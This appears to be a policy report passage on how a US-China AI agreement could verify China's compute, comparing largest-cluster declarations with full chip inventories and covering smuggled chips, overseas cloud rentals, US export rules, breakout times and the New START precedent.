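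The main argument against an amnesty is that it rewards people for breaking the law. Companies that obeyed the controls would see competitors keep smuggled chips, and smugglers might expect another amnesty later. Negotiators could limit the second problem by choosing a baseline date before the talks became public, so that nobody could rush chips into China to qualify. Nvidia's production records would show which chips were made after that date.

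Owners of smuggled chips might not believe an American promise of amnesty. A later president could withdraw it, and an investigator who had seen an entry could look for other evidence of the same sale. It also wouldn't stop prosecutions in Taiwan or Singapore. Even well-run amnesties tend to be incomplete. Australians handed in about 57,000 firearms during a national amnesty in 2017, when officials estimated that more than 260,000 were held illegally. Beijing could probably get more complete declarations from large companies, which it can order to register, than from small resellers.

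Politics may be the largest obstacle to an amnesty. The US government kept export controls out of the September talks with China, and Congress is trying to tighten those controls. American politicians would have to forgive past smuggling in return for an agreement that many of them may not want.

Anonymous entries would require less trust. China could give an international inspectorate the model and location of each chip but withhold the owner's name and the maker's serial number. Inspectors would attach their own numbered seal to each chip so that nobody could count it twice. Washington would learn only the total. But nobody could match these entries against Nvidia's sales records, which are the best independent evidence of what is missing.

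A narrow amnesty seems worth offering if the parties want an inventory, because without any protection the inventory would be least reliable for the chips that matter most. The amnesty should protect owners who register and keep the entries away from prosecutors, but it shouldn't end cases that rest on other evidence.

### What sales records and location checks could add

Nvidia's records could help auditors estimate how many chips have been smuggled. The company would list every restricted chip it had sold outside China, and auditors would check which ones were still with their buyers. The number of missing chips, minus those that had broken, would be a rough upper limit on smuggling. The audit would have to be very accurate, since 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's stock. Auditors could concentrate on smaller buyers because, as Grunewald observes, most of the alleged cases involve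 a little-known company that ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for. The changing results for Megaspeed suggest that someone other than the seller should count the chips.

Location checks could keep the records current. A server at a known place sends a request to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur could not be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. If the chip stopped replying, auditors would know to look for it, though they wouldn't know where it had gone.

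The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this kind. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Commerce could choose signals from the chip or settle for periodic audits. Rehman objects that inspections are useful only if they are random or at very short notice.

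The industry has disagreed about whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

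The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters wanted to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due that month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. His support improved their chances.

Even if Congress passes the act, it will do little about chips already in China, because it applies when a chip is exported or transferred. It also won't cover Huawei's chips. It would help an agreement by limiting the problem to a fixed stock of older chips. That would also make a single amnesty more credible, since later smuggling would be easier to detect.

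### Smuggled chips under each standard

A largest-cluster declaration works reasonably well for smuggled chips. Most known holdings of smuggled chips are too small to report, so their owners would face no new risk. China would have to list a large cluster of smuggled chips, but it could protect the owner by disclosing the chip models only to an inspectorate. But several hundred thousand H100e could legally go undeclared, which matters most under a low cap on training or a limit on total compute.

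Of the two standards, only a complete inventory could replace the present estimates of smuggled chips with a count, but it is unlikely to do so without an amnesty or anonymous entries. Even then, a cautious verifier would have to allow for at least 100,000 H100e of unregistered smuggled chips in the first years. The verifier could lower that allowance if audits of Nvidia's customers showed that fewer chips had gone missing than Epoch AI estimates.

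## Chinese-controlled compute in other countries

Unlike smuggled chips, which are missing from China's records, the chips that Chinese developers use overseas are usually well documented. But they are outside China's territory and often belong to a foreign company. The largest cluster used by any Chinese developer may be in Malaysia. If China had to report only what is on its own territory, both a list of its largest clusters and an inventory of all its chips would omit that cluster.

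### Owning, leasing and renting

A Chinese company can own a data centre abroad, lease a whole cluster for several years, or rent capacity from a cloud provider as needed. Chinese-owned sites are hard to measure because even ChinaTalk, which counts Alibaba and Tencent projects across Southeast Asia, has only a rough size range for each. American rules give Chinese companies a reason to lease rather than own. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

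Under a lease, the provider keeps the chips and the customer uses them remotely. The largest known example is ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Neither company has confirmed a chip count. According to a forecast made before the summer of 2026, their largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia, presumably this one, would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by that summer. That is roughly 625,000 H100e, nearly eight times the size of Huawei's Horinger site. A cluster that large could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 12 days if it ran in 8-bit precision at 40% utilisation.

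Tencent's lease is smaller but better documented. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the company agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Chinese customers have also signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the capacity that cloud companies are building in Southeast Asia.

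Ordinary rentals are usually smaller. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. These chips amount to about 5,750 H100e, which could do 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than Cunningham's estimate for the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tan therefore seems too dismissive in considering this enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one.

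Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on rented chips. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office accused the company of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by The Information that most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips was outside China and was vital to training the model. If Cunningham's estimate is right, about 1,400 GB300s could have finished the main training run in 100 days.

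People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train models abroad and run them at home. If so, a declaration limited to Chinese territory would cover much of the inference but miss much of the training. During training, chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to the developer's office matters little. A verifier therefore shouldn't discount a single large cluster abroad because of the delay in sending data so far, which is ChinaTalk's reason for doubting that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large training runs.

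### How much there is

ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100e comes from a simulation. The simulation assigns a range of sizes to each known Chinese project abroad and to rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplies the result to account for unreported rentals. The Johor cluster is the largest source of uncertainty.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) instead sets upper and lower bounds on the amount rented. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Removing the compute that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting the remaining buyers leaves 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that figure only by renting every chip on the market. The lower bound of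 670,000 H100e is the sum of rentals reported by journalists and companies. King thinks the true figure is probably near this lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

The forecast of 2.8 million comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) gives the report's main figures and notes that they are based on the trend before November's US rule on remote access.

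| Source | Compute abroad (H100e) | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Median and range of a simulation |
| King, May 2026, lower bound | 0.67 million | Rentals that have been reported |
| King, May 2026, upper bound | 9 million | Everything available to rent commercially |
| IFP, October 2026 | 1.0 million | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
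| IFP, October 2026 | 2.8 million | Forecast for the end of 2027, without new restrictions |

King and ChinaTalk probably relied on many of the same press reports, so their agreement around 0.7 to 1 million is weaker than it looks. If the forecast for Johor was right, that cluster alone would make up most of either figure. Even King's lower bound could be too high if some of the reported capacity isn't running yet.

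Another approach is to subtract the chips inside China from the total that Chinese companies appear to need. ChinaTalk suggests doing this with its demand-side estimate of 2.8 million H100e, and subtracting the 1.8 million in China leaves 1 million abroad. But about half of that estimate is an allowance for idle chips. Without it, the total is only about 1.4 million, less than the 1.8 million already in China.

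*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026. King was not aware of any cloud provider that had given the government a figure.

Even the low estimates are large enough to matter for an agreement. Adding 670,000 H100e would increase the 1.8 million inside China by 37%, and adding ChinaTalk's median would increase it by 57%. Both increases are far larger than 5%, which would be a respectable error for a domestic inventory.

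### The American and Chinese totals

According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), IFP expects the compute available to China, including rented and smuggled chips, to rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Overseas rentals would provide 1.8 million of that increase, and about 65% of China's compute in 2027 would come from American-designed chips.

The United States still has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet IFP puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds, a 16-fold gap in their size would correspond to about 21 months. IFP attributes part of the difference between these two lags to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So even if the declarations are accurate, a verifier can't infer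 from China's share of compute how advanced its models are.

Rented chips also make it harder to compare American and Chinese compute. An American company may own a cluster that only a Chinese developer uses. Counting the cluster by owner makes the American lead look larger than it is, and counting it on both sides inflates the world total. If an agreement capped each side's compute, negotiators would have to decide whose cap the cluster counted towards.

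### One site under three reporting rules

Consider an invented data centre in Johor with 100,000 H100e in three halls:

- Hall A has 60,000 H100e. An American cloud company owns them and leases them all to a Chinese developer for six years.
- Hall B has 30,000. The same American company rents them out by the hour, and Chinese start-ups use about 5,000 at any one time.
- Hall C has 10,000. A Chinese cloud company owns them, uses 6,000 and rents 4,000 to a Malaysian bank.

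The table shows what each government would report if the rule covered every chip.

| Rule | Who reports | What China's report misses | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | Malaysia: 100,000. China: none | All 71,000 that Chinese companies use | None, since a chip is in only one place |
| By owner | United States: 90,000. China: 10,000 | The 65,000 that Chinese companies lease or rent | Low, if each chip has one legal owner |
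| By user | China: 71,000. Others: 29,000 | Users that the provider or Beijing hasn't identified | High, if a reseller and its customer both report |

Reporting by territory is the easiest to check, because the host government can see the building and its power supply. But an agreement between the United States and China alone would not require Malaysia to report or to let inspectors in. Host countries may also not want to help. Tan expects them to object to customer checks that cost them business and extend American authority over buildings on their soil.

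Reporting by owner puts the duty on companies that know exactly which chips they have. It would also include Chinese-owned data centres abroad that use Huawei chips, which American sales records don't cover. Its weakness is most obvious with a threshold. If *T* were 10,000 H100e, China would have to list Hall C, even though a Malaysian bank uses much of it, but could leave out the 60,000 H100e in Hall A that a Chinese developer uses exclusively.

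Reporting by user is the best of the three rules for an agreement about who can train what, because it would put Hall A on China's list. China has no authority over the building, but it could order the developer to report the lease. The rule works less well for Hall B, where the customers change from hour to hour. The start-ups would also fall below a threshold of 10,000, even if China added up all their use.

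A clause could require China to report whatever its companies own or rent abroad. In this example, China would report 75,000 H100e. If the United States also reported the 90,000 that its company owns, the total would be 165,000 for a building that holds 100,000. The parties could avoid this double counting by giving each site a number and having each report state whether the company is the host, owner or user. A verifier could then count the chips once and add up Chinese use separately. In an inventory, serial numbers could serve the same purpose.

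Double reporting also makes omissions easier to detect, because the two companies that sign a lease each have their own record of it. If the American provider reported Hall A and China didn't, the mismatch would reveal the omission. This check is rarely possible for clusters inside China, where the owner and the user are usually both Chinese. The check would be less useful for Hall C, or for a Japanese provider whose government hadn't joined the agreement. China would presumably demand the same information about data centres that American companies own or use in other countries.

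### Identifying cloud customers

Reporting by user requires cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. A provider would establish a customer's legal name, headquarters and ultimate parent company before granting access to many chips. It would record how many chips the customer used and for how long, and report any customer whose use exceeded a set amount.

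Checking customers is fairly easy for the largest contracts, because a $1.2 billion lease of 15,000 B200s involves lawyers, credit checks and months of negotiation. It is much harder when a customer rents a few dozen chips for a weekend, and checking every such customer would be expensive. Tan suggests applying strict checks to customers already under American restrictions and auditing others once their compute exceeds a certain amount.

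American export rules already contain partial versions of the duty. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which allows some chip sales to China under licence, requires the buyer itself to screen remote users to keep out prohibited organisations. The Biden administration proposed a broader duty for cloud providers in January 2024, but the government has not put it into effect.

Even with identity checks, tracking customers who use several providers would require a common register, and Tan notes that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware. According to ServerNews, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called for stricter checks on identity and ownership. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, so a verifier would want to know a customer's state connections as well as its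 company name.

Even a perfect check would show only who was using the chips, not what they were doing with them. Providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, though Tan points out that they have the technical means to do so. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. The United States may therefore learn more about Chinese work on American-owned clouds than about work in Horinger, which is one argument for leaving some of this access open.

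### American law on remote access

Until November 2026, most of these rentals needed no American licence, because export law covered the movement of chips and rented chips don't move. Caijing lists exceptions, such as rentals by companies under specific American sanctions and contracts based on false information about who controls the customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of a controlled chip as an export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it was before the Senate in August. An earlier version had passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The bill would give BIS power over rentals in the United States as well as abroad, and providers that broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties.

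The administration then used its existing powers to issue a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

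Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

> H100: about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

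The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It also applies if a data centre begins serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It is taking public comments until 19 January.

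The rule resembles a duty to report compute according to who uses it, with a threshold below the lowest *T* considered here for a largest-cluster list. Licence applications could give Washington its first official list of large Chinese rentals. But the information would come from providers and suppliers, with no Chinese declaration to compare it with, and a data centre that lost its licence would drop off the list.

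The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could plausibly claim this exemption for part of its compute in Johor. An agreement should still require China to report those chips, because ByteDance might later use them for training. The rule also seems to leave out chips that Chinese customers rent inside the United States, since selling chips to an American data centre isn't an export. The House bill would cover these rentals.

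A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smuggling. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Those reports could help a verifier estimate how many chips each country has.

The rule has already affected the market. 정 reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that DAMAC, an Emirati company that has supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to Parekh. IFP's forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 is therefore probably too high, unless BIS grants licences freely or enforces the rule poorly. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip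 Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

If Chinese companies replace the computing they rent abroad with Huawei chips at home, a declaration limited to Chinese territory would cover more of their computing. But the United States would lose information about that computing, because it would no longer run on chips that American companies sold or owned.

### What each standard can do abroad

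A largest-cluster declaration is the better standard for overseas compute, but only if it covers what Chinese companies use as well as what they own. A list limited to Chinese territory could omit a cluster several times the size of any known in China. If China also had to report large leases, it would list a manageable number of contracts, which the other side could check against the providers' records. The agreement should count linked sites as one cluster and include leases that haven't started yet, to give the verifier some warning.

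A complete inventory is less suited to tracking Chinese-controlled compute abroad. China can't easily list the serial numbers of chips that its companies rent from Oracle or a Japanese cloud company, and a list of hourly rentals would quickly go out of date. China's inventory should cover the chips that its companies own abroad, while foreign owners list the rest. The verifier would still need a separate record of large Chinese users. Without the foreign owners' lists, even an inventory of every chip in China could miss about a third of the compute that Chinese companies use.

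## Which standard suits which agreement

A gap in China's declaration matters if the undeclared chips could be used to finish a forbidden training run before the other side noticed and responded. A gap that is harmless under one agreement can therefore defeat another.

### Breakout times

Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" for how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the rules. For AI, it is the time that a stock of undeclared chips would need to complete a prohibited run:

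> breakout time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Together, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second, assuming a peak of 10^15 each and 40% utilisation. They would take about 145 days to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. In the table, "unlisted" chips are those missing from the declaration, whether China hid them or never had to report them.

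| Unlisted H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | Under an hour | 7 hours | 14 days | 29 days |

These times hold only if the chips work as one cluster, nothing breaks, and the violator has the data and method ready and trains the model correctly on the first attempt. Training in 8-bit would halve the times, but splitting the work among twenty sites would cancel most of that gain.

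The same formula gives the largest gap that the parties can tolerate. Suppose they want six months to notice a violation, argue about it and respond. In 180 days, one H100 does about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and dividing the cap by that number gives the tolerable gap:

| Cap on a training run | Tolerable gap (H100s) | Share of China's estimated 1.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 9% |
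| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 80,000 | 4.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 0.09% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.01% |

An inventory with a 5% error would leave 90,000 H100e unlisted. That is acceptable for the highest cap, slightly too much for the second-highest, and more than fifty times the acceptable amount for a cap of 10^25. A list of the largest clusters could leave over a million H100e unlisted, which is too much for any of these caps if the owners could combine them.

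### Notice of frontier runs

A largest-cluster declaration is enough for an agreement that only requires notice of frontier runs, and an inventory of every university server would add little. Although Scher and Thiergart generally favour tracking chips, they argue that watching the developers with the most compute may be sufficient if a rule concerns only the most capable systems at a given time. More compute usually produces a better model, so those developers tend to stay ahead. Developers also have less reason to evade an agreement that forbids nothing, since they can train openly as long as they submit a form.

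The best recent case for beginning with the few largest actors is about companies, not countries. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each frontier AI company log all its computing by purpose, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging would be reliable against determined cheating, but they estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

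The argument for starting with a declaration of China's largest clusters is speed, because it would cover few sites and use information that Beijing mostly has already. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in a blog post that if companies capped capabilities research at 15% of their compute from January 2027, they would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. A declaration of the largest clusters could similarly give governments time to do this.

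The main objection comes from the same research group. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the disclosures a promising first step, but points out that a developer could evade almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored compute. A partial list is therefore enough to start limiting AI research, but not to sustain strict limits for long.

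### A high cap on run size

If the cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, a single cluster of just under 10,000 H100e poses little danger because it would take at least four years to reach the cap. A list of larger clusters would be enough to catch a company that broke the rule in the usual way, by training a bigger model in its biggest data centre, but not a government that combined a dozen sites below the threshold.

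Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such a government. Scher and Thiergart say that if things went well, a verifier might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. They think a verifier will more likely have to watch far more compute, because algorithms are improving, hardware is getting cheaper (about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year) and distributed training may work. A list of the top 50 would also be a poor way to learn about China, since it would probably include only a handful of Chinese sites.

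Baker and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, leave smaller users out of their rules partly to limit the harms of verification, such as exposing secrets, slowing innovation and giving too much power to whoever collects the information. But they also require a verifier to rule out hidden or scattered stocks of chips, so their narrow scope doesn't justify relying only on a declaration of the largest clusters. The verifier can leave small users alone only after establishing that they aren't working together on something large.

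A national total would help with this, with a modest loss of privacy. If China reported how many chips it had outside its listed clusters, the other side would know the largest run those chips could support, without learning who owned them. For a high cap, the best choice is therefore a list of the largest clusters plus a national total. A full inventory would be safer, but the parties could reasonably decide not to delay the agreement for it.

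*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, sets out a far more ambitious proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything) until 2040. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. If China's share of the missing 1% matched its share of the total, it would have about 18,000 H100e undeclared. Those chips would need over two years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 16 days for one of 10^25. Even 99% coverage would therefore be inadequate for a low cap, though ample for a high one.

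Friedman objects that such a system isn't "trustless", since each side must still trust the other's first declaration, the inspectors and their equipment. He is right about the first declaration, but the same problem applies at least as much to a list of large clusters. The verifier can compare a declared total with production and imports, but can't check a short list of sites that way.

### A low cap or a halt

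Under a low cap, a largest-cluster declaration is useless on its own, and even a very good inventory isn't enough. To preserve six months' warning under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a verifier would have to account for all but about one in a thousand Chinese accelerators. A count of any industrial product on this scale is unlikely to be that accurate in its first years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with this partly by moving the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. A hidden cluster of 500 H100e would break the treaty's 16-H100e limit even if it had never trained anything, so inspectors who found it could act without proving how it had been used.

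The draft also explains why a treaty shouldn't track only new chips and let the old ones go out of date. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a hidden stock doesn't become less useful to its owner when the rest of the world builds more. The researchers don't expect voluntary registration to help much either, since each government would assume that the other was holding chips back.

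A low cap is less fragile than it seems from the breakout times, because a model can exceed the cap without being dangerous. With 10,000 hidden chips, a government could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, but the resulting model would probably be weaker than those anyone could download in 2025. Repeating Grok 4's training run with those chips would take four years. The distance between the cap and the dangerous level is a safety margin, so a verifier could accept very short breakout times to the cap if the breakout time to the dangerous level stayed long.

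Better algorithms would use up this margin. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a training run started on those 10,000 chips two years from now could match Grok 4 in about six months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another jump of that size would immediately cut the time needed from four years to under seven months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well. This is the most controversial part of their plan, and neither kind of chip declaration could verify it.

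No declaration prevents a government from openly leaving the agreement. China's estimated 1.8 million H100e could in theory finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in eight days if they all worked together. Scher and colleagues recognise that letting countries keep their chips makes breakout quick. Destroying the chips and chip factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they judge that too much useful AI would be lost.

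A low cap or halt needs a complete inventory of China's AI chips, along with monitored sites, inspections and human sources. If China won't accept those, the United States shouldn't sign a low cap and rely on a list of the largest clusters to verify it.

### A limit on total national compute

A complete inventory suits a limit on total compute better than it suits any cap on training. If China agreed to hold no more than 3 million H100e and actually had 3.15 million, the 5% excess would hardly alter the balance between the two countries. But under a low cap on training, the missing 150,000 H100e could be enough to break the rule by themselves.

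The parties might at first limit growth instead of requiring an inventory. Each side would agree to add no more than a certain amount of compute a year, and inspectors would count new chips at the factories and ports. This would avoid the dispute about how many chips China already has, which current estimates put at about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. But inspectors would miss smuggled chips at both places, and the parties would still have to decide whose total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

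Agreeing on the limit would be harder than counting. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American compute at about nine times China's and considers this a more important advantage than a few months' lead in research. Limits at present levels would make that ratio permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it in second place forever, so Washington would have to be ready to threaten restrictions on trade. Equal limits would be hard for the United States to accept, because it would have to give up most of its chips or let China's stock grow about ninefold.

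Naval powers tried unequal limits in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. Japan's ships were easy enough to count, so better verification wouldn't have saved the treaty.

### What each standard would cost

The estimates below use a threshold of 10,000 H100e. If Parrack's ratio applies to a Chinese stock of 1.8 million H100e, the United States has about 16 million H100e.

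| Cost | Largest clusters | Complete inventory |
|---|---|---|
| China's entries | Five to a few dozen clusters | About 4.8 million chips |
| American entries | At most 1,600 clusters, probably far fewer | At least 6 million chips |
| Access for inspectors | Listed sites and a few suspicious buildings | Random visits to owners of all sizes, factories, some access to military sites |
| Time to set up | Months | Probably more than a year for the list, and longer before anyone trusts it |

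A chip inventory can be less intrusive than a largest-cluster declaration in one respect, because it leaves out data centres that have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a country had to report every data centre above about 5 megawatts, inspectors would visit sites running classified government networks, many of which contain no AI chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to computing other than AI. A largest-cluster declaration can also avoid most of this problem if it defines clusters by their accelerators rather than their power supply.

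The United States would have more to list under either standard, but China would probably give up more secrecy. American companies announce many of their large sites, and outside researchers have already traced most of the world's chips outside China to their owners. If both countries listed their largest clusters, Beijing would learn little that it couldn't find out anyway, while Washington would learn the operators and chip models of Chinese sites that no outsider has identified. China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as more detail about how American companies use their clusters.

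Allowing both countries the same percentage error would also be unfair to China. A 5% error in the American inventory would leave about 800,000 H100e unlisted, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. The same error in China's inventory would leave 90,000, which would take 161 days to complete that run. China should therefore insist that both sides meet the same absolute limit on missing chips, which would require the American count to be nine times as accurate. Washington might then be less enthusiastic about a complete inventory, despite its interest in Chinese chips.

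The two sides need not bear equal burdens if they want different things. Scher and Thiergart imagine China fearing that an American project is about to produce superintelligence, threatening war, and obtaining an agreement that mostly monitors the United States. China might accept this arrangement in exchange for access to older American models or a share of the economic benefits. The American declaration would then have to be more complete than China's.

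### New START's partial count

New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows that a partial count can be worth having. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It left out warheads in storage and all short-range nuclear weapons, and counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. In March 2023, the treaty counted 1,419 American warheads, fewer than two-fifths of the 3,748 in the whole American stockpile that September.

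The two governments exchanged detailed lists of their missiles and bombers every six months, gave each one a unique identifier and reported when they moved one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. Inspectors could check the largest clusters under an AI agreement in much the same way, by choosing a few racks at random.

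The partial count worked because most of the uncounted strategic warheads couldn't be used without a missile or bomber that the treaty counted. Arming bombers with stored weapons might have taken days, but putting spare warheads back on a whole missile force would have taken months or longer, and the other side would have had a good chance of noticing. Russia's short-range weapons didn't depend on counted launchers, but they couldn't reach the United States from Russian territory.

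Large clusters would be comparable to the missiles in New START only if frontier training required them. If a government could train a frontier model on many small clusters, it could use the uncounted chips without moving them. New START is therefore a good precedent for an agreement on notice of frontier runs, a weaker one for a high cap, and not a precedent for a halt.

The treaty's later history is discouraging for anyone hoping to start with a narrow agreement and expand it. When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on short-range weapons within a year of the treaty taking effect, but no such negotiations followed. In October 2020, Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year, but the two governments couldn't agree on how to verify it. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its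 participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with its original partial count unchanged. Negotiators of a compute agreement would do better to write the later stages into the original text.

### A mixed design

Many of the proposals already expect to proceed in stages. Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation among their best practices, and Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency long before a halt. IFP, the Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. A first agreement could combine the most useful parts of both standards:

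> Each party shall report in detail every cluster of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, including clusters that its companies own or rent abroad. For all its other accelerators, including those of its armed forces, it shall report one national total for each chip model. Inspectors shall record the serial number of every new accelerator at the factory where it passes its final test.

Suppose China lists 30 clusters with 900,000 H100e between them and reports another 850,000 elsewhere. The total of 1.75 million would be close to the central estimate of 1.8 million, but the verifier wouldn't know what the 850,000 in smaller sites were doing. If a tenth of that smaller-site capacity worked together, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 170 days.

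Two measures would reduce this problem. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the smaller sites each year. Governments could also persuade small owners to move their chips into large data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for this, or cheap shared computing so that universities and start-ups don't need to own chips. Each chip that moved would go from the national total to a listed cluster, and no one would have to compile a register of small owners.

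Factory monitoring should start as early as possible, even before China has listed its smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that once every new chip goes into a monitored facility, a verifier only has to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. If China's chip stock keeps growing at its present rate, delaying factory monitoring by a year could add as many untracked chips as China has now. If China refused to open its factories, the parties could still begin with the clusters and the national total, but the total would become harder to check every year.

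The parties could then extend the declaration as they moved to stricter rules:

| Stage | Listed individually | Reported as a total | Strictest suitable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clusters above 10,000 H100e | Nothing | Notice of frontier runs |
| 2 | The same, plus new chips at the factory | All other chips, by model | High cap on run size |
| 3 | Clusters above 1,000 H100e, plus new chips | All other chips, by model and province | Limit on total compute |
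| 4 | Every accelerator | Exempt military chips, if any | Low cap or halt, with monitored sites |

Waiting could also make an inventory harder to agree on. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government clusters probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see advanced AI as decisive for national power. A country would find it harder to sign an inventory if doing so meant admitting to a secret project.

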